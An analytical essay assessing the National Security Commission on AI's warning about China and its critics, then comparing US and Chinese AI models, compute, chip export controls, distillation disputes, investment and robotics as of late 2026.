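Klare, who had read the January draft as a military warning, attacked the final report in *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, published in The Nation. He quoted the warning accurately and placed it in a Cold War tradition of alarm about weapons "gaps". The commissioners had invited the comparison by proposing a second National Defense Education Act, modeled on the law Congress passed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Klare predicted that research universities would become outposts of the Defense Department, that scholars with slight connections to China would lose their jobs, and that money for medicine and climate would go to weapons. He wanted Congress to ask first whether AI would decide future battles.

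Some of Klare's account went beyond the Commission's text. He described an all-out drive to "overtake" China, although the Commission thought the United States was ahead. He also forecast that exchanges would be closed, which is hard to reconcile with his acknowledgment that the commissioners opposed cutting all scientific ties.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defended the report on the day of its release. Its *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) welcomed the report as the start of a national technology strategy and argued that American supremacy in AI was "not a given". This is a good argument for having a plan, but Klare objected to the kind of plan it was. The commissioners' written testimony is a more direct answer to that objection. In it, Schmidt and colleagues asked for talks with competitors about how AI might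 destabilize a crisis, and repeated the Commission's proposal for a shared nuclear commitment with Russia and China. Schmidt told Axios, "We don't have to have a cold war."

At the House hearing, talks with rivals came up in only a few sentences near the end of an answer about human control of weapons. Louie spoke there of training Americans to "fight in this next arms race". Klare was wrong to treat the report as a call to cut China off, but he judged well how Congress was likely to receive it.

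Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the research behind the 2026 history, made a different objection. He calls the idea of a race toward a decisive strategic advantage, in which the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently, a "dangerous fiction" and worries that it could become self-fulfilling. If Americans hurry because they believe China is racing to AGI, Chinese leaders may see the hurry as a threat and start racing too, and people in both countries who want to slow down for safety will lose the argument. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard a similar concern at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's opening line made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

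The evidence that Beijing was not racing to AGI is fairly strong. China's national "AI+" program, a plan to spread AI through the economy, does not mention AGI, and the government had not gathered the country's computing power into one effort. Chan (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers wanted a general-purpose technology to improve industry and services. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they are pursuing AGI, and government priorities can change. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, cautiously mentions exploring paths to general AI.

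Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection weakens the claims made in 2025 much more than the Commission's. The Commission did not predict a race to AGI. It expected many of AI's largest effects to come from applying existing methods, which is close to what Chan describes China as doing. China could still become the world's leader in AI, in one of the senses the Commission meant, without any interest in AGI.

Several commissioners came from large technology companies, and the Commission recommended large public spending on AI. According to Ignatius, critics argued that this funding would subsidize companies that were already very profitable, and that Schmidt and his colleagues were advancing their industry's interests. Under hostile questioning about 5G at the 2021 hearing, Schmidt said he had "a large stock position in Alphabet", Google's parent company. Asked later about the power of big technology firms,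 he said that in his own view, not the Commission's, winning the global competition would require large companies, and Congress should regulate their conduct where it had complaints.

Schmidt also drew criticism for helping shape AI laws without publicly disclosing his investments in AI startups. When he testified to the House again in May 2023, his *Truth-in-Testimony Disclosure Form* (Schmidt, 2023) listed directorships including one at Rebellion Defense, a military software company.

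The commissioners' employers were public knowledge, and Congress had chosen most of the members for their knowledge of the industry. SCSP replied to the critics that the investments would benefit all Americans. Parts of the program support this claim, since the Commission wanted shared computing power so that universities and startups could compete with the biggest firms. But it planned to build that resource partly from cloud computing, which several of the commissioners' companies sell. These interests don't make the forecast false, but they do make the commissioners' agreement with one another weaker evidence than agreement among people with nothing to gain.

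## Whether China is on course to overtake the United States

At the end of 2026 the United States has the most capable AI models and several times as much computing power as China. China leads in AI papers, patents, industrial robots and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk a great deal since 2023, but recent estimates of how far China is behind range from about three to nine months.

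### The best models

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. Every model at the top of that index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) treated AI models like students and tasks like exam questions, assuming that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It estimated every θ and δ from which models solved which tasks. It then drew one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, and found that the American line was about eight months ahead.

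DeepSeek's own results put V4 only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the difference from CAISI's estimate. V4 scored 96% or 97% in three mathematics contests, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the outcome, but its estimate is still the better of the two because it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and developers can't easily tune a model for a test they haven't seen.

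Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a gap that looks much smaller, 2.7% as of March, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The percentage means little by itself, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. At scores of around 1,500, 2.7% is about 40 points, which means that people prefer the American model's answer roughly 56% of the time. In May 2023, according to scores reported by Fortune (2026), the gap was more than 300 points, which corresponds to a preference of about 85%. China has clearly caught up a long way in answering everyday questions, but Arena is a weaker test of long programming jobs, where CAISI found some of the widest gaps.

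The two kinds of test gave different results again in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 tests on flaws in browser software, K3 never took full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. The assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking.

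*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure. It measures the time since a public proprietary model first scored as high as the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 3 December the lag was 93 days, counted from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The lag grows daily until the next Chinese release. It was 53 days when Moonshot launched Kimi on 24 October and 64 when the company published the weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads in open-weight models by about three months.

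Two other estimates fall in between or overlap. One is from a study of Chinese open-weight models by the UK's AI Security Institute, which NDTV reported. The other is from Dan Wang, who writes on China's economy, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

| Source and period | What it compares | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best models of each country | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
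| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, via NDTV, 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and leading closed models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Wang, in Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | Leading laboratories of each country | 6 to 9 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public proprietary models | 93 days |

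Some of the disagreement is about method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that model scores rise in jumps and rarely match, so an analyst must either compare a Chinese model with the American one scoring next above or below it, or fit smooth curves. Raschka used the next American model at or above Kimi's score, which tends to make the lag look shorter. CAISI fitted trend lines, which smooth out the jumps but can miss a sudden advance like K3.

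These figures cover only released models. OpenAI cancelled a release in September over safety concerns (Parrack, 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*), so the American lead may be longer if unreleased models are counted.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing products.

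In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters reported disagreement over how much distillation had helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An unnamed American official said Washington saw it as the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, before the advisory came out.

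Moonshot attributed K3's progress mainly to its own changes to the architecture, including a new way of handling long texts. She Zongming (2026) added in a Chinese-language column, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation. This is some evidence against the idea that Chinese laboratories only copy. But Moonshot could have collected outputs from American models before the defenses went up, and an original architecture doesn't rule out training on another model's answers.

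The columnist also described the reasoning behind the American accusation, which is that distillation speeds up a follower but can't put it in the lead. If both that reasoning and the American official are right, the narrowing gap is weak evidence of whether China will overtake the United States.

### Chips and computing power

China trails by much more in computing power. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much for AI, and Wang says seven. In testimony for the Hudson Institute, David Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that Huawei's 2026 production will add only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as American production.

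Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has nonetheless said that China is "right behind us" in this technology. Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI agree that Chinese hardware is closing the gap on several measures, but point out that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia.

They get many of those chips through gaps in the export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total. Chinese companies also legally rented Nvidia chips in other countries, a practice that a US agency was reviewing by August 2026 (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). A count of the chips inside China misses these rentals, so it can understate the computing power available to Chinese laboratories.

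A nine-to-one advantage in compute speeds up American research less than ninefold. Parrack compares a leading American laboratory with a Chinese counterpart and gives the American one about 3.5 times the compute, which might speed up its research by a factor of 1.9, roughly the square root of 3.5. The gain is smaller than the compute ratio because some experiments depend on the results of others and can't be run at the same time. But once a model is finished, nine times the compute can run about nine times as many copies of it.

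The American advantage could also shrink. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but called the lead fragile because of limited electricity, slow permits and political opposition to data centers. China leads in energy infrastructure, according to the Stanford index.

### Money, research and people

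American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to Stanford. The ratio exaggerates the difference because Chinese state funds also invest in AI, as ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* notes, and large companies pay for much of their AI work from their own revenue. The gap between companies' spending is still wide. A Brookings analysis of the two countries' AI strategies compares Alibaba's plan to spend more than $53 billion over three years with Microsoft's AI capital spending of about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

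China produced 23.2% of the world's AI publications and 69.7% of its AI patent filings, according to the Stanford index. But American patents received more than half of the citations from later patents, which supports researchers' 2021 doubts about counting Chinese patents. The evidence on talent is less favorable to the United States. The index reports an 89% drop in AI talent migrating to the country, which weakens the worldwide recruiting advantage that Eric Schmidt and Graham Allison had described. But Wang sees American laboratories attracting many Chinese researchers with higher pay and more compute.

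### Robots, adoption and military use

China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, and installed them at nine times the American rate. This is strong evidence of automated manufacturing but weaker evidence of leadership in AI, because a robot that repeats the same weld may need no AI. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, told a Beijing conference in August 2026 that robotics was only approaching its "ChatGPT moment" and still needed software breakthroughs, according to *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026). If those breakthroughs come, China's factories and suppliers would be well placed to use them.

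Some analysts think a single ranking misses what China is trying to do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limited resources and government policy have pushed Chinese developers to compete on things other than raw capability. DW describes a strategy of "good enough" open-source models. A company that wants to sort parcels or answer customers may prefer a cheap model it can adapt over a better one it has to rent. China could then lead in adoption while its models stay several months behind. It's hard to tell how far this strategy is a choice, since a country short of advanced chips would have reason to do the same.

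There is too little public evidence to rank the two countries in military AI. The hacking tests of Kimi K3 show an American lead in one skill with military uses, but the Commission's military warning was mainly about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, and the country with better models won't necessarily adopt them faster.

### How the earlier projections turned out

Schmidt predicted in 2017, and again with Allison in 2020, that China would overtake the United States in AI around 2025. China did not do so in models or computing power.

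Schmidt himself thought China had caught up early. At Harvard in November 2024 he said he was surprised that chip restrictions had not held it back, and the next month he told ABC News that China had been a couple of years behind but had "caught up" within six months. Epoch AI's index, however, shows China lagging throughout that period. In August 2025 he and the technology analyst Selina Xu argued in *The New York Times* that Silicon Valley was too preoccupied with artificial general intelligence, while China concentrated on putting existing AI to use. This is closer to his view in 2020, when he expected China's strength to be in applications.

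The Allen Institute projected that China would overtake the United States in the most-cited 1% of AI papers by 2025. This projection is harder to judge. Stanford's 23.2% figure covers publications of every quality, so it doesn't test the projection. Papers from 2025 have also had little time to collect citations, so a fair test needs a few more years.

Allison and Schmidt's claim that brain power matters more than computing power has held up better than the compute figures might suggest. Chinese laboratories stayed within months of the frontier with a fraction of the hardware, partly because of their skilled engineers and partly because of whatever they gained from distillation. But every model at the frontier came from the United States, which has more compute, so talent does not seem to have been enough to take the lead.

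Both applications and breakthroughs have mattered so far in the 2020s. China's robots fit the forecast about applications, but the most valuable advances came in general-purpose language models, where the advantage Allison and Schmidt attributed to China in payment records and face photographs made little difference.

### Which trends changed

The Commission's warning applied only if current trends continued, and several did not. In August 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with $39 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing, slightly more than Schmidt and Robert Work had estimated was needed. That October the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers.

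Washington then loosened its export controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The administration expected the sales to increase American market share while preserving the US hardware lead, but critics saw a security risk (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*). IFP estimated that the resulting rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, giving Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China's own factories could supply that year.

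Policy changed direction again in November 2026, during a scandal over restricted Nvidia chips that had reached China. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had issued a rule on remote access to American chips. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated that the restricted chips in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity, and they expected further laws. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, judged that a middle path between bargaining with China and strict enforcement was more likely than either.

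Federal research money changed much less. In May 2024 four senators were still urging Congress to reach the Commission's target of $32 billion a year. According to the Atlantic Council, spending on the main science agencies has fallen well short even of the levels that Congress authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act. The government therefore very likely missed the target. The Atlantic Council also cites a Stanford report that found that academics with access to computing power typically have one to eight AI chips, while industry researchers may have thousands.

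Private companies supplied the money instead. American private investment in AI in 2025 was almost nine times the Commission's annual target for federal research. Investors were responding largely to the commercial success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, rather than to the Commission's report.

### Scoring a conditional warning

If the United States is still ahead in AI in March 2031, that won't show whether the warning was right. The Commission's supporters can say that the country stayed ahead because it acted on the warning, and critics can say that China was never going to overtake it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the United States had kept selling China its best chips.

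If China does overtake the United States in AI, the Commission's warning will be easier to judge. The Commission would have been right about China's capacity, and either its remedies would have been too weak or Washington would have applied too few of them.

Brookings attributes Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute to both export controls and limited capital. The scale of smuggling suggests that the controls matter, since companies would be unlikely to take such risks for chips they could easily replace. Anthropic, which sells models that compete with Chinese ones, argues that China can catch up only if America makes it easier. But American companies have spent so much more that they would probably have a large lead in compute even under free trade, so the controls probably widened a lead that private investment would have created anyway.

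If the gap widens in the next year or two, after the November crackdown, it will be difficult to tell whether smuggled chips, overseas rentals or distillation had done most to keep Chinese laboratories close. As Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*, Washington and the American laboratories moved against all three in the same month. A widening gap would therefore be weaker evidence that Chinese laboratories had depended on American chips.
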